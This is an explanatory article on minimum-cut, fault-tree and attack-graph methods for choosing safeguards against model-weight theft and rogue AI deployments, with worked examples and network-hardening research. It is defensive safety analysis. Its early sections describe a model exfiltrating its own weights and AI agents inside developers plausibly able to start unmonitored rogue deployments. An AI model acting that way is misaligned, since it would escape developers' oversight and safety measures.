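# Minimum-cut reasoning in AI safety cases and control protocols

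## Attack paths, cuts and safety cases

Minimum-cut reasoning is a method of choosing safeguards. An analyst lists the possible routes to a harm, notes the steps each one depends on, and looks for the smallest or cheapest set of controls that blocks every route. Military planners have used it on railways, and engineers have used it on nuclear plants and computer networks. It is also relevant to companies that develop advanced AI models, because they have to guard these models against theft and unauthorised use but cannot guard everything equally well.

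### What a developer has to prevent

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model, and can retrain it until its safety training no longer has any effect. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of the weights out of the developer's control, whether by outside hackers, by an employee or by the model itself when it works as a software agent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats this as mostly an ordinary data security problem with a few peculiarities. The defender benefits from the size of the file and the predictability of a language model's normal traffic. However, legitimate users expect to send a model enormous numbers of requests every day, so a good deal of data leaves the data centre anyway, which helps the thief.

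A rogue deployment is a running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. The term comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The essay distinguishes copies that run on someone else's hardware after an exfiltration from copies that run inside the developer's own data centre, where an AI agent, an employee or an intruder starts them without the usual monitoring. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, uses the term only for AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which excludes cases where an employee secretly runs the model for private gain. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity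 to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

A developer who wants to persuade a board or a regulator that such events are unlikely enough can write a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It has four parts:

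- The objectives fix what "safe enough" means. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- The arguments are the claims that together imply that the developer has met the objectives.
- The evidence supports those claims, for example with test results or reports from outside experts who tried to make the system fail.
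- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running.

In a safety case, the burden of proof is on the developer, and reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of following fixed design rules. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

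For a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, Redwood Research proposes a safety case in two parts. The developer shows that, while the safety measures are in place, the model will not directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will begin. Minimum-cut reasoning fits the second part better because a rogue deployment or a theft of weights is a single event, and an analyst can at least try to list all the ways it could start. Directly causing a catastrophe could instead take a long and varied series of actions.

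### Fault trees and attack graphs

Engineers use a standard diagram, the fault tree, to show the ways an unwanted outcome can happen. The analyst begins with that outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), advises analysts to "think small" and go back only one step at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or a lack of water in the pipe that feeds it. A burst main in the street comes several steps later. At each step the analyst joins the causes with a gate. An AND gate means the higher event needs all of the causes below it, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The process ends at basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

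Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that a fault tree does not model everything that could go wrong. It covers a single top event and only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, so it omits any route that nobody thought of.

Security researchers adopted the diagram in the 1990s. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace the first version to 1991 and count more than thirty related methods since. In an attack tree, the top event is the attacker's goal, and the basic events are mostly the attacker's actions. *MATRA* (2026) applies attack trees to AI agents using four layers, from top to bottom: the harm, the objectives an attacker must reach, general techniques, and the concrete openings that a particular system offers for each technique.

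An attack graph also shows the order of the steps. Its points are situations, such as "the attacker holds a working password", and its links are the actions that lead from one situation to the next. Any chain of links from the attacker's starting point to the goal is an attack path. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) points out that a full threat model also has to cover which assets matter, who might attack them and what the consequences of a loss would be, although people sometimes equate it with an attack graph.

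Analysts usually want a fault tree's minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but not if any one of them is missing. In *Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack*, Youngblood and Le Blanc (2018) find the minimal cut sets for a small industrial system that cools hot nitric acid on its way to a reactor. Their top event is acid that flows too hot while the operators' instruments look normal. There are six minimal cut sets, each with two to four events. Some begin with a broken part, and others with a false signal from a saboteur. All six include a false reading of the acid's outlet temperature.

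That false reading is a bottleneck, a step that all or most of the known routes to the harm must pass through. A thermometer that nobody can tamper with would block all six combinations. It would show the operators that the acid was too hot but would not cool it, so they would still have to act in time.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer's analysts have found two ways in which model weights could be lost. In the first, an attacker uses a stolen credential (event a) and bypasses an approval step (event b). In the second, the attacker controls a compromised server that already has access to the weights (event c). In either case the data must then leave the data centre in an unnoticed transfer (event e). The top event, loss of the weights, happens if

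((a AND b) OR c) AND e.

To find the minimal cut sets, analysts write AND as multiplication and OR as addition, and multiply out:

(a·b + c)·e = a·b·e + c·e.

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, so the minimal cut sets are {a, b, e} and {c, e}. {a, c, e} also leads to a loss, but it is not minimal because c and e are enough without a.

The same algebra works on larger trees. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1981, applies it to an electric motor that keeps running when it should have stopped. That tree has seven minimal cut sets, of which six contain two failures each and one contains four. The set of four may be more likely to occur than its size suggests, because three of its failures are timer failures, and a single fault could disable all three timers if they are identical.

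Once the analysts have the cut sets, they can calculate the probability of each. Suppose the events in the weights example are independent, with probabilities of 0.2 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.05 for c and 0.1 for e over some fixed period. The first cut set then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 and the second 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which add up to 0.007. The exact probability of loss is 0.0069. The sum is 0.0001 too high because it counts twice the case in which all four events happen. In large trees, analysts often have to use approximations of this kind. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial for nuclear risk analysts, notes that the double counting is very small when failures are rare but can become significant when likely events appear in many cut sets.

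Weglian also describes ratios that rank the basic events. One is the share of the risk that would vanish if an event never happened, and another is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain. The ratios for the weights example are as follows.

| Event | Probability | Share of risk that vanishes if it never happens | Rise in risk if it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stolen credential | 0.2 | 28% | 2.1 times |
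| b: bypassed approval | 0.1 | 28% | 3.5 times |
| c: compromised server | 0.05 | 71% | 14.5 times |
| e: unnoticed transfer | 0.1 | 100% | 10 times |

The unnoticed transfer is the bottleneck, so a perfect control there would remove the whole risk. But the compromised server has the largest number in the last column. A compromise is currently unlikely, presumably because somebody already protects the server, and the developer would lose more by neglecting that protection than by neglecting to monitor outgoing data. An analyst who looked only for the best place to add a control could miss this.

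### Prevention sets

To rule out the top event, a defender must stop at least one event in every minimal cut set. A set of controls that does this is called a prevention set. In the example, the minimal cut sets are {c, e} and {a, b, e}, so a control against e breaks both. Without that control, the defender must stop c to break {c, e} and either a or b to break {a, b, e}. The minimal prevention sets are therefore {e}, {a, c} and {b, c}, since removing any control from one of them would leave a cut set unbroken.

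A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The minimal prevention sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cut sets. The minimal cut sets are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the minimal prevention sets, so either list can be derived from the other. In the example, the minimal hitting sets of {e}, {a, c} and {b, c} are {c, e} and {a, b, e}, the original cut sets.

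A shortcut for small trees is to swap every AND with an OR and every OR with an AND, read each letter as "this event does not happen", and multiply out again. The example becomes (a + b)·c + e = a·c + b·c + e, whose three terms are the prevention sets. Reliability engineers call these minimal path sets. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a path set as a set of basic events whose non-failure keeps the system working even if everything else fails, and finds the minimal ones with the same swap.

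In some fault trees, preventing any single event is not enough to prevent failure. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a formal language for questions about fault trees, contains a small tree with two minimal cut sets of two events each and no event in common. The tree has four minimal path sets, each containing one event from each cut set, so a defender of that system needs at least two controls.

*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) proves the hitting-set relation for security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which computers check each other's identity. Here assumptions, such as that a certain key stays secret, take the place of controls. In the paper's opening example, one computer, B, sends a number to another, A, which signs it to prove its identity. The three candidate assumptions are that A's key is secret, that B's key is secret, and that the number is new. One attack fails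 if A's key is secret. Another fails if the number is new. A third, more elaborate attack fails if either key is secret. A secret key for A and a new number stop all three attacks. B's key doesn't matter, because whatever stops the first attack also stops the third. This is why analysts discard cut sets that are not minimal. An analyst who kept the third attack on the list might protect B's key unnecessarily.

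Mittal and Thakkar also show that the smallest sufficient set is unique exactly when every minimal attack has only one assumption that stops it. Here, each route to the weights contains several events that the defender could block, so the developer has three options and needs some further reason to prefer one.

The amount of detail in the tree affects that preference. Youngblood and Le Blanc consider a component that an attacker could corrupt either remotely or on site, so protecting it takes two controls. If the server in the weights example is like that, {a, c} and {b, c} need three controls each, while {e} still needs only one, and each additional way in increases the bottleneck's advantage. The advantage shrinks if the analysts find a second way out, such as physically removing storage devices, because e then needs two controls. The number of controls therefore depends partly on how finely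 the analysts have divided the ways in and out.

Real controls also fail sometimes, and a set that blocks each route only once provides no backup when one does. Defence in depth means placing several barriers on each route. Youngblood and Le Blanc build this into the method by requiring at least two blocked events in every cut set. In a test model with 96 minimal cut sets of three events each, one set of fourteen blocked events meets this requirement. In the weights example, the smallest sets that meet it are {a, c, e} and {b, c, e}.

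The probabilities give a rough idea of how much the extra controls help. Suppose each control makes its event ten times rarer without ruling it out.

| Events with a control | Chance of loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0069 |
| c | 0.0025 |
| e | 0.00069 |
| a and c | 0.00070 |
| a, c and e | 0.00007 |

A control on c alone is not a prevention set, because it leaves open the route through the stolen credential, which accounts for most of the remaining risk. The prevention sets {e} and {a, c} reduce risk by almost the same amount, but {e} needs one control instead of two. Controlling all three events reduces risk by another factor of ten. That further reduction depends heavily on the controls failing independently, because a single cause that disabled all of them would eliminate it.

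### Minimum cuts in graphs

Graph theory uses the word "cut" in nearly the opposite sense from fault trees, where a minimal cut set lists the things an attacker needs. A minimum cut in a graph is the lowest-weight set of links whose removal separates a starting point from a goal, so it lists things for the defender to remove.

The graph version comes from military planning. In the 1950s Ted Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, and Frank Ross, a retired general, studied how to interrupt rail traffic from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. Schrijver (2002), in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*, describes their work, drawing on their 1955 report, which the Pentagon declassified in 1999. Harris and Ross drew the railways as a network of 44 districts and 105 links and estimated how much each link could carry. They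 calculated that the network could carry a maximum of 163,000 tons. They also found a set of links, labelled "The bottleneck" on their map, that had the same combined capacity and whose loss would stop all the traffic.

Harris had also put the problem to Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, two mathematicians at RAND. They presented it as a search for the largest possible flow, although, as Schrijver shows, Harris and Ross had wanted the cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved the max-flow min-cut theorem, which makes the two searches equivalent because the largest flow a network can carry from start to goal equals the capacity of its smallest cut.

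The weights example is small enough to check by hand. Draw four points: the attacker outside, the attacker with a credential, the attacker with access to the weights, and the weights outside the data centre. Link a leads from the first point to the second, b from the second to the third, c from the first straight to the third, and e from the third to the fourth. Suppose that it takes two weeks of engineering work to block a, three to block b, two to block c and six to block e. There are four ways to divide the points into a group that contains the start and a group that contains the goal, and each division requires the defender to block every link that leads from the first group to the second:

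- With only the start in the first group, the links are a and c, at a cost of 4.
- If the credential point joins the start, they are b and c, at a cost of 5.
- If only the goal is left in the second group, the single link is e, at a cost of 6.
- If the start and the access point stand together, the links are a and e, at a cost of 8, which is wasteful because e would do by itself.

The first three are the three minimal prevention sets, and the minimum cut is {a, c}. The costs can also be read as capacities, as if the links were railway lines. Two units can travel along a and then b, and two more along c. All four then continue along e, which has room for six. The largest flow is therefore 4, which equals the cost of the minimum cut.

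In the max-flow min-cut theorem, no flow can be larger than any cut, because all traffic has to cross every cut somewhere. It is harder to prove that some flow always fills some cut completely. This is useful to a defender, because a cut and a flow of equal size prove that no smaller cut exists in that graph.

Counting weeks of work instead of controls also changes the best choice from e to a and c together. If every link took one week to block, the largest flow would equal the largest number of routes that share no link. That number is one here because both routes use e, so the minimum cut would again be {e}.

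The theorem covers graphs in which the attacker needs to complete only one path. The example fits because an attacker can carry out a and b one after the other. When an attack needs several separate conditions at once, the defender again faces the general hitting-set problem, which no known method solves quickly in every large case.

The vocabulary is easy to mix up, and "path" changes sides along with "cut".

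| Term | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut set (fault trees) | events that are together enough for the attacker | {a, b, e} and {c, e} |
| Attack path (graphs) | links that take the attacker to the goal | a–b–e and c–e |
| Minimal prevention set, or minimal path set (fault trees) | events that the defender must stop | {e}, {a, c} and {b, c} |
| Minimum cut (graphs) | the cheapest links for the defender to block | {a, c} at the costs above |

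Harris and Ross objected that railway specialists treated a network as a bundle of separate through lines, when traffic could still take another route after all of those lines were closed. An AI developer who blocks each attack on a list, without asking how the steps might recombine, could likewise leave a path open. Harris and Ross also wrote that estimating the capacity of a line was "largely an art", which they left to experts, while relatively inexperienced assistants could do the calculation that followed. The work probably divides the same way for AI developers. The algebra above takes minutes, and nearly all of the uncertainty lies in which events belong in the diagram and what their probabilities are.

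A minimum cut is optimal for the attack diagram as drawn, and it concentrates a developer's effort on very few controls. It remains unclear whether this makes weight theft and rogue deployment less likely in practice, because the chosen controls may fail together and the attacker may take a route missing from the diagram.

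## Enterprise networks: finding the fewest weaknesses to fix

The weights example has four events, so an analyst can draw its attack graph by hand. A company network can have thousands of machines, each with its own flaws, accounts and permissions, and nobody can work out by hand how an intruder might combine them. Since the 1990s, computer security researchers have developed programs that draw the attack graph and look for the smallest set of fixes. Drawing the graph takes a lot of data, and finding the smallest set of fixes is computationally harder than finding a minimum cut.

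### How a program draws the graph

Security scanners of the 1990s produced a list of weak points for each machine. In 1998 Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, objected that such lists gave little idea of how an intruder could combine the weak points. They proposed a program with three inputs:

- Attack templates describe single steps of known attacks, with the conditions that each step needs and the change that it makes.
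- A configuration file describes the network: which machines exist, what software they run and which can connect to which.
- An attacker profile lists what the intruder starts with, such as tools, money or physical access to a machine.

The program can start from the intruder's goal and work backwards, much as an analyst does with a fault tree. It finds every template that ends in the goal, fills in the names of real machines and users, and treats each step's conditions as new goals. It stops when it reaches something the intruder already has. In Phillips and Swiler's small example, the goal is a user account on a machine M, which accepts logins without a password from certain users of two other machines, A and B. The intruder has physical access to B but not A, so only the route through B is complete. Because the program joins templates wherever they fit, it can find routes that nobody has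 recorded as an attack.

Each link can have a probability of success. If the links are independent, the probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities along it. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the product into a sum, so that 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 becomes 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. The most likely route is then the shortest one, and standard route-finding algorithms find it quickly. Phillips and Swiler recommended also looking at all the nearly shortest routes, because the probabilities are only estimates. They had not yet built a graph of realistic size. They also warned that the templates and the configuration file would be very valuable to an attacker.

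The size of early attack graphs was a serious obstacle, because each point describes the state of the whole network at one moment. A network with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as "the intruder has an account on machine B", has up to 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, and every extra fact doubles the maximum. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023), a survey of 70 kinds of attack graph, distinguishes these state-enumeration graphs from dependency graphs, in which each point is a single condition and the links show what causes what. A dependency graph needs only 20 points for the same 20 facts, plus perhaps one for each possible attack.

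The saving usually depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an intruder never loses anything already gained. The program can then start with the facts that are true at the outset and keep adding whatever any attack makes true until nothing new appears. It never has to check whether a later step has undone an earlier one. Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues (2007) note in *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks* that the analyst must then do more work to recover the actual attack sequences.

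Monotonicity is sometimes false. An attack may crash the service it exploits, but a monotone model still treats that service as available. Such errors mostly overestimate what the intruder can do, so they are more likely to make a defender apply a needless fix than to hide a real route. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* is more critical. It argues that monotone methods cannot represent real-world situations, and it proposes a compromise between monotone and non-monotone models.

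Gaps in the data are more dangerous. InformIT, a technology publisher, describes a tool that can combine vulnerability scans, machine inventories and firewall rules to find every attack path, provided the scan data are complete. If the scan misses a server, the tool misses every path through it. Existing methods also deal mostly with known flaws, as Borbor, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out. A 2005 survey listed the main problems as scale, collecting the data, working out which machines can reach each other, and turning graphs into recommendations. In 2023, Wachter considered these problems still partly unresolved.

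### The smallest set of fixes

In 2002 Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, asked which is the smallest set of security measures that makes a network safe. Their example network has two machines, one of which runs a database, behind a firewall that happens to let everything through. The intruder starts from a computer outside and wants full control of the database machine. An intrusion detection system watches the traffic between the outside and the two machines, but not the traffic between the machines themselves. Four kinds of attack are available:

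- a break-in through a remote-access service, which gives full control at once but works only against the machine without the database;
- a misuse of the file-transfer service, which makes a machine trust other computers that it should not trust;
- a login without a password from a computer that the machine now trusts;
- a local flaw that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's account.

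To draw the graph, Jha and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model for violations of a stated rule. They modified it to report every violation instead of the usual one, so the graph covers every attack possible in the model. A longer version, *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002), points out that such a model can also include broken connections, users' mistakes and administrators' repairs. The graphs grow fast. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four kinds of attack, and more flaws and firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 points and 68,364 links.

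In the small network, the intruder needs all of the last three kinds of attack to succeed, so each is a bottleneck, and ruling out any one of them would protect the database. The break-in through the remote-access service only helps the intruder stay undetected.

Jha and colleagues label each link of the graph with the attack it represents, and they call a set of attacks critical if every path to the goal contains at least one of them. A proposed set is therefore critical if deleting the links with those labels makes the goal unreachable. This is easy to check, in time proportional to the size of the graph, but finding the smallest critical set is much harder.

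A plain minimum cut gives each link its own weight, but in a computer network one measure can remove many links at once. Suppose that three routes to a server share no links, but each begins with the same software flaw on a different machine. The maximum flow is three and the minimum cut is three links, yet a single patch, applied everywhere, closes all three routes. The max-flow min-cut theorem still holds for the links, but the minimum cut no longer gives the number of patches needed. Fast minimum-cut algorithms rely on the maximum flow being equal to the minimum cut, so they don't carry over to finding the fewest patches.

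Phillips and Swiler had found the same divide when they considered where to put monitors. An efficient method can find the fewest monitors that observe every likely attack a given number of times if each monitor watches only one link, but the problem becomes as hard as the general hitting-set problem if a monitor can watch several.

### Why it is a hitting-set problem

The proof by Jha and colleagues has two directions, and the easier one starts from an attack graph. The attacks on each path form a set, and a critical set must contain at least one attack from every such set, just as a prevention set must contain at least one element of every minimal cut set.

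Jha and colleagues also show how to do the reverse and turn any hitting-set problem into an attack graph. Their example has three elements, s1, s2 and s3, and three sets to hit, {s1, s2}, {s2, s3} and {s2}. Each set becomes a separate chain from the start to the goal, with one link for each element, in order. A link is labelled with its element if the element belongs to the set, and is blank otherwise. The three chains are therefore (s1, s2, blank), (blank, s2, s3) and (blank, s2, blank). An intruder can follow any one chain, so the defender has to stop at least one labelled step on each. The paper notes that {s1, s2} does this, though s2 alone is enough.

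The graph stays small because it needs only one point for each combination of a set and an element, plus a start and a goal, for a total of eleven points here. A fast method for every attack graph would therefore be a fast method for every hitting-set problem. Nobody has such a method, and the problem is NP-complete.

A small attack graph can represent an enormous number of attack sets. If an intruder passes through 30 stages and can use or skip a particular attack at each one, there are 2³⁰ possible sets, or about a billion. Listing them all and then looking for a hitting set is impractical.

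### The greedy algorithm

Jha and colleagues settle for a greedy algorithm, which always makes the choice that looks best at the moment:

1. For each attack, count how many of the remaining attack sets contain it.
2. Pick the attack with the highest count and add it to the list of fixes.
3. Delete all the links with that label from the graph.
4. Repeat until the intruder can no longer reach the goal.

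They state that the counting is fast if the graph has no loops and no path uses the same attack twice.

A small example shows how the algorithm can go wrong. Suppose there are six routes, and three flaws, P, Q and R, that several routes share. Each route also has one step of its own.

| Route | Attacks on the route |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, R, own step |
| 2 | P, R, own step |
| 3 | P, own step |
| 4 | Q, R, own step |
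| 5 | Q, R, own step |
| 6 | Q, own step |

R appears on four routes, while P and Q appear on three each, so the algorithm picks R. This leaves routes 3 and 6, which share no flaw, so the algorithm needs two more fixes, for a total of three. Fixing only P and Q would have closed all six routes.

Jha and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm never chooses more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the smallest possible number of fixes, where d is the largest number of attack sets that contain any one attack. In the example, d is 4 and the sum is about 2.08, so the greedy algorithm could not have chosen more than four fixes when two are enough. The sum grows slowly, reaching about 7.5 when d is 1,000 and about 14.4 when d is a million. Phillips and Swiler note that the general problem of choosing defences is hard even to approximate within less than a logarithmic factor, so no fast method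 is likely to have a much better guarantee. They add that real attack graphs may have special structure that makes the problem easier, and later work on Windows networks supports this.

Jha and colleagues also split the work into two steps. They look for a small set of attacks to rule out, and then for a small set of measures that rules them out. Both steps are hitting-set problems. The split can miss the best answer, because ruling out five attacks with one measure is better for the defender than ruling out two attacks that need a measure each. *Cost Minimization of the Attack Graph for Thwarting Network Attacks* deals with this by giving each measure a cost and solving the whole problem at once as an integer program, a standard way to find the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. Integer programs can also take very long in the worst case, but general-purpose software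 often solves large ones quickly.

### Adding probabilities

A critical set rules out the goal completely. Often an administrator can afford only one more measure and wants to know which helps most. Jha and colleagues answer this by treating the attack graph as a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps depend on a decision and others on chance. Each state s gets a value V(s), the intruder's probability of reaching the goal from there:

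- V(s) = 1 if s is the goal.
- Where the intruder chooses the next step, V(s) is the highest value among the states that can follow.
- Where chance decides, V(s) is the average of the values of the following states, weighted by their probabilities.

The program applies these rules repeatedly until the values stop changing. The method still works when some probabilities are unknown, because it can treat those steps as the intruder's choices instead of chance events. It assumes that the intruder makes the best choice at each one.

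Jha and colleagues made up the probability that each attack in their example network escapes detection: 0.2 for the break-in through the remote-access service, 0.5 for the misuse of file transfer, 0.05 for the login without a password and 0.8 for the local flaw. The intruder wants to control the database machine without setting off an alarm, and can reach it either directly from outside or through the other machine. Multiplying the probabilities of the monitored steps along each route reproduces their results.

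| New sensor | By way of the other machine | Directly from outside | Intruder's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.2 |
| on the database machine | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 0.16 |
| between the two machines | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.025 |

The sensor on the database machine sits at a bottleneck that both routes pass through, but it barely helps because it misses the local flaw four times out of five. The sensor between the machines covers only one route, where it cuts the intruder's chance of success by a factor of forty. The intruder then switches to the direct route, so the overall reduction is a factor of eight. A bottleneck is therefore worth guarding only if the control there works well, and the defender has to recheck the next-best route after each improvement.

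### Fixing the starting conditions

An administrator can rule out an attack only by changing one of the conditions it needs, for example by switching off a service or tightening a file permission. In 2003 Steven Noel and colleagues therefore proposed minimising over the conditions that hold before any attack begins. Dewri and colleagues explain that only these starting conditions are strictly under the administrator's control, and that an intruder may get around a measure applied later in the attack by taking a different path.

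Wang, Noel and Jajodia (2006), in *Minimum-cost network hardening using attack graphs*, develop this into a formal method. They argue that their solutions are easier to enforce because an administrator can disable each starting condition independently, which is not true of attacks. Suppose that attack x needs conditions p and q, attack y needs p and r, and either attack is enough for the intruder. The goal is then

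x + y = p·q + p·r,

with the same algebra as in a fault tree. An analysis of attacks would conclude that the defender has to remove both x and y, but it would not give the price, because switching off p removes both at once. An analysis of conditions gives two minimal options, {p} and {q, r}. If p is a service that staff use every day and costs 5 to switch off, while q and r cost 2 each, the cheaper option is {q, r} at a cost of 4.

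In larger graphs, the program replaces each intermediate condition with the attacks that produce it, and each of those attacks with the conditions it needs, until only starting conditions are left. If the graph contains a loop, such as when access to one machine leads to a second and access to the second leads back to the first, a naive program would keep substituting forever. Wang and colleagues' algorithm avoids such loops in a single pass through the graph.

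All of this assumes that the defender can afford complete protection. Dewri and colleagues consider an administrator who can't, and look for the best trade-offs between the cost of the measures and the damage that remains possible. Cost includes installation, operation, downtime, incompatibility and training. Damage includes lost revenue, downtime, recovery costs, public embarrassment and legal penalties. Their hypothetical test network has four machines, six attack scenarios and 19 possible controls. They search the 2¹⁹ (about half a million) combinations of controls with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best solutions found so far.

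They also ask what happens if one control fails. Every one of the best trade-offs they had found, except doing nothing, became worse when a single control failed. They then searched for sets of controls whose remaining damage doesn't rise after any single failure.

| Number of controls | Cost | Remaining damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 21 | 10.5 |
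| 6 | 26 | 0 |

Dewri and colleagues prefer the set of controls that costs 12. The set that costs 8 consists of patching a messaging program on the data server and also disabling it. A minimum cut would never include both controls, because either one blocks the same attack. The second is a backup, as in defence in depth.

### Active Directory

Many large organisations use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in Windows networks. Intruders can spread through these networks without exploiting a software flaw on each new machine. When someone logs in, the machine usually keeps a credential so that they don't have to retype their password. An intruder who controls the machine can use that credential to take over other machines on which the same person has administrative rights, then repeat the process there.

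Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, call this an identity snowball attack. The points in their attack graph are machines, accounts and groups of accounts, and a link from one point to another means that whoever controls the first also controls the second. Removing a link means revoking a permission or changing where somebody logs in. At an AI developer, the same kind of graph would show which staff accounts and machines lead, step by step, to the servers that hold the model weights.

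Dunagan and colleagues used sparsest cut, a method related to minimum cut that finds links that are easy to remove relative to how much of the network they separate. A plain minimum cut needs a start and a goal, but an attacker could compromise any machine first, and they didn't want to make administrators name the machines most worth protecting. In a network of 100 machines, removing one link to isolate a single machine separates 99 pairs of machines. Removing five links to split the network into two halves of 50 separates 2,500 pairs, or 500 per link, so the split is the sparser cut.

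The other difficulty is that many permissions are there for a good reason. Heat-ray, Dunagan and colleagues' system, proposes a few changes at a time, and an administrator accepts or rejects each one. A machine-learning program uses these answers to estimate how acceptable other changes would be, and the estimates become the new weights for the next round. Some changes are easy, such as removing rights that people keep after they change jobs. Others need more care. Accounts with rights over many machines often log in to all of them to run automated scripts, which exposes the accounts' credentials on every machine. Dunagan and colleagues found a safer way to run such scripts and converted one with fewer than 20 lines of new code. In a few cases their guidelines did not work, for example because a powerful account had to log in to tens of machines.

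Dunagan and colleagues tested Heat-ray on data from one real organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. Before the changes, an intruder on almost any machine could compromise many others. The changes that Heat-ray identified reduced by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of the organisation. An administrator selected these changes in only a few hours. This is probably the best evidence from a real network that cutting a small number of links can work at scale, but the result measures what an intruder could reach in the graph, not how often attacks succeed. Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack inside a large company at the time. They studied only one organisation in detail because the data amount to a map for attackers.

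Identity snowball attacks have since become much easier to plan. BloodHound, a tool used by both attackers and administrators, draws the graph of an Active Directory network and finds the shortest path to the Domain Admin, the account with the highest privileges. A commercial version also ranks links as choke points. According to Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), a link's score is the number of points from which an intruder could reach the most privileged accounts through it. This ranking scores each link separately, so the top two may well lie on the same routes, and removing both may achieve little more than removing one.

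### Blocking links on a fixed budget

Durkota, Lisý and colleagues observe in *Game-Theoretic Algorithms for Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graphs* that most work on attack graphs ignores how attackers react to the defence. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) models this reaction. The defender blocks a limited number of links, and the attacker, who knows which ones, takes the route to the Domain Admin with the best chance of success. If blocking a link takes an hour of checking and paperwork, the defender can block eight in a working day.

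Blocking a link in this model uses up a set amount of the defender's budget, which can differ from link to link. If the budget were large enough to cut off the Domain Admin completely, an ordinary minimum cut would find the way to do it that uses the least budget. With a smaller budget, the defender has to decide which routes to leave open, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Guo and colleagues prove that it stays hard even if all attack paths are short.

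Their fastest method relies on the unusual shape of Active Directory graphs. These graphs look almost like trees, since good practice is to follow the organisation chart, and most points have at most one link leading onwards. A chain of such points has no side exits, so blocking any one link is enough to cut it. The method can therefore treat each chain as a single link, which shrinks the graph considerably, and solve the smaller problem as an integer program.

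Guo and colleagues tested only on synthetic networks from two public generators, because organisations treat the real graphs as sensitive. They gave the attacker 20 possible starting points, usually far from the Domain Admin. They set the chance of failure at 20% for links that depend on somebody being logged in and 5% for the rest. They also made links far from the Domain Admin more likely to be blockable. The table shows the attacker's average chance of success over ten trials.

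| Network | Blocks | Greedy choice | Best fixed set | Randomised blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 points, 18,795 links | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.335 |
| 5,997 points, 18,795 links | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.270 |
| 12,001 points, 45,780 links | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.179 |
| 12,001 points, 45,780 links | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
| 3,015 points, 12,775 links | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.303 |
| 3,015 points, 12,775 links | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.191 |

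The greedy method blocks one link at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the attacker's chance of success. In two of the three networks, its sixth to tenth blocks did not reduce that chance any further, probably because the attacker had several equally good routes. Blocking only one of those routes makes no difference, so evaluating links one at a time shows no benefit from blocking any of them. In the largest network, the best set of ten links reduced the attacker's chance to 0.117, less than a third of what remained with the greedy method.

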